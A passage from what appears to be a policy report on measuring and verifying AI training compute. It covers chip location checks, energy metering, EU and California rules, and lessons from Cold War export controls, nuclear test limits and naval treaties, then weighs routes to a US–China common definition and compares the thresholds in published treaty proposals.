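A chip's response time can also help prove where it is. A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

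Nvidia is preparing location checks for AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article reports an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between two buildings in the same city.

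A chip count reveals nothing about a model, but governments may still be reluctant to share the size and location of their data centres, especially military ones.

### Measuring energy use

Utilities already meter large data centres. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s uses roughly 70 gigawatt-hours, assuming 16-bit precision, 40% utilisation and about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment. On 100,000 chips, the run would draw about 100 megawatts for a month. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of only 0.15 megawatts.

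The electrical load of large-scale AI computing is hard to hide from a utility, but estimating operations from energy use is unreliable. Newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour, and a meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training.

Adding data on network traffic and chip activity makes AI training easier to identify. Researchers have built classifiers that identify it with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, although nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. A classifier with 95% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 other jobs.

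*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a finer measurement, the electric current flowing into a single GPU. A monitor compares this current with a reference recording of the declared workload. The monitor doesn't need to read the code, but the check depends on a genuine reference recording. The check tests whether the GPU is doing the declared kind of work, but it doesn't count operations.

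| Quantity | Evidence | Likely error | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based FLOP | Model configuration, token counts, training logs | About 6% for one conventional model; up to 30% allowed in the EU | Size and design of the model, amount of data |
| Hardware-based FLOP | Allocation logs, data sheets, utilisation | Threefold range if utilisation is unknown, sixfold if the number format is too | Number of chips, length of the run, efficiency of the software |
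| Chip-hours | Scheduler logs, cloud bills | Small for a complete log; about 6% projected for an audited allocation | Division of hardware between activities; code and data if the auditor checks the classification |
| Installed capacity | Purchase records, serial numbers, inspections, satellite images | Small at declared sites, unknown elsewhere | Number and location of chips |
| Energy use | Utility meters, current sensors | No published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone | The site's power use over time |

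### What regulators can check today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

The EU's legal position has strengthened since then. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

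A developer's staff can also tell the Commission about an unreported run. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that people working with AI providers can use to report possible violations.

These powers make a false report riskier, but they do not let the Commission measure training compute itself. The documents still come from the developer, and evaluations measure a model's capabilities rather than the compute used to train it. Even the complete weights would reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters could have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 60 trillion. The April finding therefore still holds for the EU, although the Commission can now demand the records behind a reported figure.

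Auditing also requires people who can interpret the records. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

California has a similar gap, because whether a developer falls under SB 53 depends on a training compute total that the developer calculates itself. The Carnegie study of the law by Ziosi et al. describes a system in which companies manage and disclose their risks and government bodies verify their claims, but that verification concerns risks and safety practices rather than the compute total.

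### Handling totals close to the threshold

If a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP allows the EU's 30% margin of error, a developer that declares 8 × 10^25 may have crossed the threshold without making a false declaration. The true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. The Commission introduced the margin partly because developers have to estimate totals before training ends.

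A buffer zone deals with this. The law keeps its main duties at 10^26 but requires a report from 7.7 × 10^25, which is 10^26 divided by 1.3:

| Declared total | Where the true total could be | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.7 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 | None |
| 7.7 × 10^25 to 10^26 | On either side of 10^26 | Report the total and keep the records for inspection |
| Above 10^26 | On either side up to 1.43 × 10^26, above it beyond that | All duties |

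The developer in the example would have to report. The regulator could then ask for a second estimate by the other method, or for the chip-hour records. If this evidence narrowed the error to 6%, the true total would be between 7.5 × 10^25 and 8.5 × 10^25, clearly below the threshold. If the margin were 6% for everyone, the reporting duty could start at 9.4 × 10^25, so developers would benefit from better measurement.

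The objection that a buffer simply moves the threshold down is weak, because a developer aiming for 7.6 × 10^25 would give up almost a quarter of its permitted compute to avoid some paperwork. A more serious limitation is that a buffer only covers errors within the margin. A developer that declares 5 × 10^25 for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 also escapes the reporting duty, unless an auditor finds the missing chip-hours.

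The EU has a weaker version of this safeguard. Under its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers whose estimates fall below 10^25 to monitor their compute closely throughout the model's life and to notify the Commission if they will cross the threshold, but they do not have to report that they are close to it.

A government checking another country's declarations also needs a buffer above the threshold. If its own estimate could be off by 30%, it can be sure of a violation of a 10^26 limit only when the estimate exceeds 1.43 × 10^26. Better calibration would shrink that buffer, as it did for estimates of nuclear test yields.

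### The trade-off between relevance and verification

The quantities that best reflect a model's capabilities tend to be the hardest to check. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and was a reasonable proxy for capability. It was also comparatively easy to audit because it was usually one long job on a fixed group of chips.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data now contribute more to what models can do. Much of the computation they use goes to generating model output, which looks the same to an auditor as serving customers, except that the developer later trains on the output. A definition that includes this computation is a better guide to capability, but an auditor can apply it only by tracing the output through the company to see whether it was used for training.

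Inspectors can count installed hardware without learning anything about a model, but the count doesn't show how the hardware is used. In a year, 100,000 H100s could perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, enough for 12 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Their owner could instead use them all year to answer customers' questions. A limit on hardware would treat both uses alike.

A sensible compromise is to keep the legal threshold in FLOP and require chip-hour records as evidence, with a count of installed chips to check whether the records are complete. The auditor would then need confidential details about the model only if the records left the total FLOP uncertain.

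Meters in the chips could eventually reduce the need for such access by counting operations directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design that would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area, but finds that no working prototypes exist. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. A meter that only counted operations would not distinguish training a model from running failed experiments or serving customers, so the auditor would still need the developer's records to decide which operations belonged to the model's total.

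## Measured limits that rival states agreed on before

The United States and China have not agreed on how to measure AI training. But rival states have agreed on measured limits for exported computers, nuclear tests and warships, and in each case the choice of measurement caused problems that took years to fix.

### Computer ratings in CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes its broad lists of goods that needed a licence for sale to the Eastern bloc. The Soviet Union had no say in these lists, and the conflicting interests were commercial ones among the allies. For example, American supercomputer makers complained that Japan enforced its controls loosely and let Japanese companies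 sell in markets closed to American ones.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It had 40 members by 2006, including Russia but not China. Members agree on the control lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Russia and the United States therefore shared a definition of a powerful computer, but the United States still restricted sales of such computers to Russia.

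#### Composite Theoretical Performance

New computer architectures made an earlier American measure, the Processing Data Rate, difficult to interpret consistently, as Lawrence found in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a 1988 government report. From 1991 the United States used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

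The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, part of its 1998 control list, sets out the calculation. For each processing unit, the exporter takes the calculating rate R and adjusts it for the word length WL, the number of bits in each number:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. (The current US chip rating, TPP, counts a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.) If several units share a memory, the CTP is the rating of the fastest unit plus 75% of each of the others. Four units of 1,000 Mtops each give 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 Mtops.

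The formula discounted units with separate memories more heavily as their number grew, and further if their links were slow. With fast links, 300 units of 1,000 Mtops each had a CTP of about 143,000 Mtops. The discounts were realistic, since 300 processors rarely work 300 times as fast as one, but they made the CTP laborious to calculate.

#### Why the limits kept rising

The US threshold for a supercomputer was 195 Mtops until the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised it to 1,500. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 1998 list controlled computers above 2,000 Mtops. By 2001 the level in *Category 4* of the US control list was 6,500. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports a limit of 190,000, after Wassenaar's members agreed to changes in December 2002. The agreed level rose 95-fold in four years.

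Governments raised the limits mainly because ordinary products kept reaching them. Johnston reports that by 1993 the 195-Mtops threshold was restricting sales of American workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which were outside CoCom, could sell similar machines freely. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already concluded that fixed supercomputer thresholds were obsolete and recommended an approach that tracked advances in computing, but governments kept negotiating new fixed numbers.

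Clusters could exceed even the raised limits. In August 2000 the United States set a limit of 28,000 Mtops for sales to countries such as Russia and China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the auditor of the US Congress, pointed out that people had already linked readily available computers into clusters of about 70,000 Mtops. None of the individual machines needed a licence. GAO called the export control system ineffective, although it noted that running a home-made cluster was harder than building one.

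#### Adjusted Peak Performance

According to GAO, a Commerce Department advisory committee responded to the auditors' recommendation by bringing government and industry experts together to develop a replacement for CTP. The United States and Japan proposed the new formula in 2005, and Wassenaar's members accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that an export rating must be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and must produce one number per computer. CTP was no longer easy to complete because some calculations needed confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the result.

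Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) adds up the weighted speeds of a computer's processors:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the initial limit was 0.75 WT.

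One of the guide's examples is the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from ordinary AMD processors. Each processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle:

- The speed of one processor is 0.0052 trillion operations per second.
- Multiplying by 0.3 gives an APP of 0.00156 WT.
- A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors has an APP of about 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit.

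If a buyer installed 4,096 equally fast processors in groups of four and connected the groups by Ethernet, a common office network, the APP would be only 0.00624 WT. The rule adds up the performance of processors across a specially designed network but rates an ordinary cluster by its fastest single machine.

APP therefore left the cluster problem unsolved, partly on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 0.75 WT because it recognised that China already had commodity clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers. The limit focused on specialised machines that governments could still control. The Bureau had considered alternatives, such as counting processors or including memory and interconnect bandwidth, but found that they were hard to define or required even more confidential data.

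The formula is still in use, but the limit has changed. Wassenaar's members raised it at their December 2009 meeting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and later lists set it at 29 WT. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department also uses APP in its control list, even though China is outside the arrangement, so a technical definition can evidently spread beyond the agreement that produced it.

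APP is a poor guide to AI hardware, however, because a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. A chip built only for 8-bit and 4-bit training would escape the limit no matter how fast it was. More importantly, a limit on training would require a government to check what a rival state does on its own territory, whereas under Wassenaar it rates products that its own companies want to sell and can ask those companies for the design.

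### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests by yield, the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

#### A treaty with a blank for the number

In March 1974 the US and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to seek a ban on nuclear tests above an unspecified yield. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, recalls his work as deputy head of the US delegation, which negotiated a complete treaty in Moscow in five weeks. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, gives the Soviet account. The delegations had instructions to agree on the text and leave the threshold blank. President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev settled on 150 kilotons at their summit in July.

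The 150-kiloton limit was a real constraint. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above it between 1972 and 1976, when the limit took effect.

The negotiators also had to separate weapons tests from "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for tasks such as excavation and putting out oil-well fires. Because an inspector could not tell the purpose from the explosion itself, the two governments classified explosions by location. Any nuclear explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and explosions elsewhere came under a separate treaty, signed in 1976, with the same 150-kiloton limit for each explosion.

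#### The dispute over Soviet yields

Each side was to monitor the other with its own instruments, mainly distant seismometers. These record P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. The magnitude m of the signal rises with the logarithm of the yield Y:

m = a + b × log10(Y)

American seismologists could work out a and b for Nevada from tests with known yields. But Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that differences in the crust and upper mantle made explosions at the Soviet sites produce stronger P waves than Nevada explosions of the same yield. The Nevada formula therefore overestimated Soviet yields. With b at 0.8, for example, a signal 0.3 units stronger makes the yield look 2.4 times as large, so a permitted test of 150 kilotons appears to be about 360 kilotons.

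*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a US government explanation from 1976, describes the negotiators' plan to exchange geological data and the yields of certain "calibration tests", so that each side could compare stated yields with the signals it had recorded. But the exchange depended on ratification, which was repeatedly delayed. From 1976 the US and Soviet governments observed the 150-kiloton limit without the data they needed to check it.

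Accusations of Soviet cheating soon appeared in American newspapers. Ifft writes that scientists could not refute them because the measurements were compatible with yields above or below the limit. FAS's *TTBT* reproduces an understanding between the two governments that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. This tolerance covered bombs that exploded more powerfully than their designers predicted, but not errors in the other side's measurements.

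British seismologists corrected for the geology more effectively and estimated lower Soviet yields. Experts eventually accepted that these estimates were more accurate. Other seismologists who made such a correction estimated that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 had almost identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. That pattern fits a country testing right up to the limit, but Ifft writes that it is still not known whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded it.

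The dispute was partly political. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then presented it as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. Better science alone might not have persuaded people who wanted testing to continue.

#### The Joint Verification Experiment and the 1990 protocol

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure a nuclear explosion on their own territory. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. They tested an American method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it is crushed shows the yield. Ifft reports that both sides were satisfied with the results and more confident that they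 could verify the treaty.

They then agreed on a new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). It defines the measurement methods, the test sites and even the minimum size of a rock sample. Several of its provisions address problems that a compute limit would also have:

- Verification rights begin well below the limit. A planned yield above 35 kilotons allows on-site inspection, and one above 50 allows measurement by cable or by seismic stations on the testing country's territory.
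- Explosions within a circle two kilometres across and a tenth of a second count as one test, with their yields added together. A country could not stay under the limit by splitting a large explosion into several small ones at the same place.
- If a test has an unusual layout, the other side can demand a "reference test" with a standard layout and compare the two.
- If a country conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side may still measure two of its largest tests that year by cable.

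The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after the signing. Soviet teams measured two American tests under it, but American teams never measured a Soviet one because Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1991.

Both sides could already detect large underground explosions before the 1988 experiment, which made them more confident in their measurements. Such an explosion sends a signal around the world that the testing country cannot stop, but an AI training run sends no comparable signal.

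### Standard displacement in the Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets by displacement, the weight of the water a ship pushes aside. Displacement equals the weight of the ship and everything on board, so it depends on how heavily the ship is loaded.

The treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the complete ship, "fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", including ammunition, food and drinking water but not fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose warships needed large tanks to cross oceans. The treaty also defined a ton as 2,240 pounds.

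The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each new battleship to a standard displacement of 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships in total, and Japan could have 315,000. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a country could build.

#### Checking a ship's weight

Each government calculated the weight of its own ships, and nobody had a right to inspect them. For new battleships and aircraft carriers, it had to tell the other governments the standard displacement, length, width and draught (how deep the ship sits in the water).

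The dimensions allow a rough check on displacement, because a ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet. A cruiser that is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, has a draught of 18 feet and fills 54% of a box of that size displaces about 10,000 tons. Each extra foot of draught adds roughly 700 tons. A foreign naval officer might read the draught from marks on the hull but would not know how much of the weight was fuel, which could exceed 2,000 tons on a large cruiser. Excluding fuel was fair to navies with long distances to cover, but it made the limit harder for outsiders to check. Excluding failed experiments from a training compute total has a similar drawback, because the chips' records include them.

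#### How designers and governments responded

The major navies soon treated 10,000 tons as the normal size for a large cruiser. Designers saved weight wherever they could, sometimes more than they needed to. The American *Pensacola* was about 900 tons under the limit, and its designers could have used that weight for armour.

Governments also looked for gaps in the wording. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the *Ryūjō* as a smaller carrier that would not count towards its total. The United States built two new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, of about 36,000 tons each. The limit was 33,000 tons, and it used a 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack to justify the excess.

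Some governments exceeded the agreed limits. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons. British officials assessed one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, and concluded that it was over the limit. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons. After trials and a typhoon exposed weaknesses in their lightly built hulls, strengthening helped bring them to about 11,000 tons.

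The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept standard displacement as the measure and closed some of the gaps by counting small carriers and limiting the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers. The system still ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than those of Britain and the United States. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936.

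A rival may get another chance to measure a warship, because ships take years to build and an overweight one stays overweight. But a training run can end within a month, and inspectors cannot tell from the finished model's weights how much computation produced them.

### What carries over to a compute limit

The delegations in Moscow agreed on the method before the number, which probably helped because they could write rules without knowing exactly which tests the rules would forbid. The order matters even more for computation. A yield of 150 kilotons is the same amount of energy whichever instrument measures it, but 10^26 FLOP has no fixed meaning until governments decide whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If governments chose the number first, each would know which of its own companies' models a proposed counting rule would exempt.

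Joint calibration should also come before the limit takes effect. The United States and the Soviet Union planned it in 1974 but applied the limit first, then argued for more than a decade over measurements that an exchange of data could have improved. A single calibration exercise would not be enough for AI training, because developers change their chips, number formats and training methods within months, while the rock under a test site stays the same. The protocol's guarantee of regular measurements is therefore a better model than the 1988 experiment alone.

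Governments should expect developers to design models to fit just under a limit, as governments themselves did with cruisers and Nvidia did with the H20. The limit can still work if a model just below it is acceptable. But such a model becomes more capable every year as algorithms improve, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same abilities. Wassenaar's members had the easier task of raising theirs, which let their companies sell more.

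## How rival states could agree on a common definition

Two governments can count training compute the same way without setting the same threshold or attaching the same legal consequences to it. The counting rule is the easiest part to agree on because it doesn't forbid anything by itself.

Countries already share a measure of data-centre energy efficiency while setting their own limits. Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, defines how to measure it. A Chinese plan of 2024 set a target of 1.25 for new large data centres, while Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires 1.2 for those opening from July 2026.

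### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The United States and China discussed AI in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this their first AI dialogue, although officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold another AI dialogue in November. The White House said that the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

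Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

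The leaders have therefore agreed on a word without agreeing on a measurement for it. The incident channel could still create a practical need for a common measurement, because officials who report a dangerous model to each other have to describe it, and its training compute would be a natural detail to include.

#### How China measures computing capacity

Chinese plans measure the speed of the country's hardware, not the number of operations used to train a model. In October 2023, six Chinese government bodies set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS (3 × 10^20 FLOP/s) by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has converted national capacity into 32-bit terms in its reports, but figures for AI capacity often assume 16 bits. At 16 bits, 300 EFLOPS equals about 300,000 H100s, while at the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed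 it equals about 4.5 million.

China has no training compute threshold in force, though Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that a draft for a Chinese AI law used one. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for a unified system of standards for computing power. Negotiators could start from this official text, but the call appears in a passage about building infrastructure, and the plan does not propose counting training runs.

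#### Other governments and international bodies

The EU has the most detailed counting rules, but the European Commission wrote them for companies that sell models in Europe. The EU and the United States published a joint list of AI terms in 2023 and expanded it in 2024. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international organisations. Washington may therefore find a bilateral agreement easier to accept than a UN standard.

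In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses evidence but cannot set rules. An international network of government AI institutes has run joint tests of models, but Belfield's list of its members does not include China. The United States and China both take part in the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The committee published a standard defining general AI terms in 2022 and one on how organisations manage AI in 2023, but neither contains a method for counting training operations.

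The ISO/IEC committee seems the best existing place to write such a method, because engineers from both countries already work there and a standard would not commit either government to a limit. However, an international standard usually takes several years to develop.

### Four routes to agreement

The routes differ mainly in how much damage a false declaration could do.

| Route | What each state concedes | Who must trust whom | How it changes |
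|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting unit, national thresholds | A duty to report a second figure | Each government trusts the other's regulator to pass on honest totals | Both agree on changes to the counting rule; each sets its own threshold |
| Conversion table between regimes | A breakdown of each training total | Each government trusts the other's breakdown | Officials revise it whenever a national law changes |
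| Technical annex revised by experts | Some control over definitions | Both governments trust the experts, and each other not to block every change | Experts propose; governments can object |
| One binding limit | The right to train larger models | Each government needs confidence that the other has no hidden chips | Both governments approve every change |

#### A common reporting unit

Under this route, a developer would calculate its total compute using the common rule and report it alongside the figure its own law requires. The EU could keep its presumption at 10^25 FLOP, California could keep its duties at 10^26, and China could continue to have no threshold. A false report would mislead the other government but would not let a developer escape an international limit, because no such limit would exist.

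National laws differ in what they regulate as well as in their numerical thresholds. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI rules in five jurisdictions, finds that China and the United States regulated particular technologies, such as generative AI, while the EU, Canada and Brazil combined this with rules for applications such as healthcare. A common unit of compute does not affect these choices. It also does not restrict any training, so a government that wants to stop dangerous training would see it only as a preparatory step.

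#### A conversion table

A conversion table would let every country keep its existing definition, but it could not use a single ratio between two definitions, because the ratio depends on how a developer trained the model. For example, total compute is about 1.05 times pre-training compute if pre-training makes up 95% of the total, and twice pre-training compute if it makes up half.

The table would need separate entries for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reused models. Each government could then add up the entries that its own law counts. This is more flexible than a common total but reveals more about the developer's methods. It also becomes unwieldy as countries join, because five definitions require ten pairwise conversions, compared with five if the countries report in a common unit.

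#### A technical annex

An annex would hold the counting rule, the chip ratios and the permitted error, so that governments could revise them without renegotiating the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that leaves many such details to annexes. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country agreed on the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

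Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure for technical changes, the Executive Council has 90 days to examine a proposal. If it recommends the change, the change passes unless a member state objects within another 90 days, and takes effect 180 days after official notification. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances lets a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries tighten limits on substances already controlled, and the change binds every member. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept a majority vote on their most important technology. They might accept the convention's procedure for changes to how compute is counted, since each could still object.

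Experts can judge whether a new technique belongs in the count, but the training limit needs a different procedure because how much risk to accept is a political decision.

#### One binding limit

A shared prohibition requires a common counting rule, threshold and legal effect, as well as far more intrusive checks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP.

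Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with domestic rules and extending them internationally later. Their rules don't depend on a training limit. One option would require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. States that agreed on such percentages would still need a common way to add up work done on different chips.

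The common reporting unit is the best place to start. Governments could add the itemised entries where their laws differ, and move the rules into an annex once they have some experience using them. A binding limit could follow if the reports proved reliable, but the earlier steps would be useful even without one.

### The thresholds in published treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in several proposals. Its prohibitions range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP:

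| Proposal | Approval, licence or report | Prohibition | Hardware threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibition from 10^19 |
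| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Extra checks from 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibition from 10^20 |

Two of these entries seem to differ from the original texts. The table presents 10^25 FLOP as a firm prohibition by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). But their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, gives it as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and says that crossing it would bring higher scrutiny. They do want a system that can stop training above some critical level.

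Aguirre's two speed thresholds also apply to different things. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* set 10^18 FLOP/s as the speed above which a cluster would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to continue computing. The 10^20 FLOP/s limit caps how fast a model runs when producing output, so a company could own a larger cluster if it used the chips for many separate copies of a model.

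The lowest hardware threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues is equivalent to 16 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, compared with about 100 for Miotti and colleagues and about 1,000 for Aguirre.

#### Different ways of counting

The proposals also count operations differently. Scher and colleagues use either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the equivalent is proportional to bit length, 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed their limit. An 8-bit operation would still count as one, so developers could not lower their totals by switching to shorter numbers.

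Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the model, including the training of any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Aguirre does not count trials that people judged and discarded. A student model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the outputs of a parent trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore exceed Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, although the EU would not count the parent's training.

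#### Why the levels differ by a factor of 1,000

The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Differences in counting rules explain only a small part of the gap.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes Scher and colleagues, compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It therefore wants a limit well below the current frontier, although it does not consider today's models dangerous enough to justify one by themselves. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, and a training run at that limit costs about a million dollars.

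MIRI also expects algorithms to improve before a treaty takes effect. It cites a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025) proposes prohibiting full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence but allowing supervised systems that compete with human experts. Its limit of 10^27 FLOP is close to the training compute that David Sacks attributes to today's leading models, so it would mainly stop the next generation. An international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger models were safe.

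*Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal, recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP because ChatGPT was around that size. Neither that figure nor 10^27 comes from a measurement of where danger begins, so all of these figures are best treated as starting points for negotiation.

#### Lower limits and hidden chips

A lower limit forbids more runs, but it also lets smaller hidden sites break the rules. The table assumes H100s working at 16 bits and 40% utilisation:

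| Hidden site | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

*How to Catch a GPU* explains why the smaller sites are hard to find. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building that size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

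A lower threshold also increases the number of sites to check. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government hid them.

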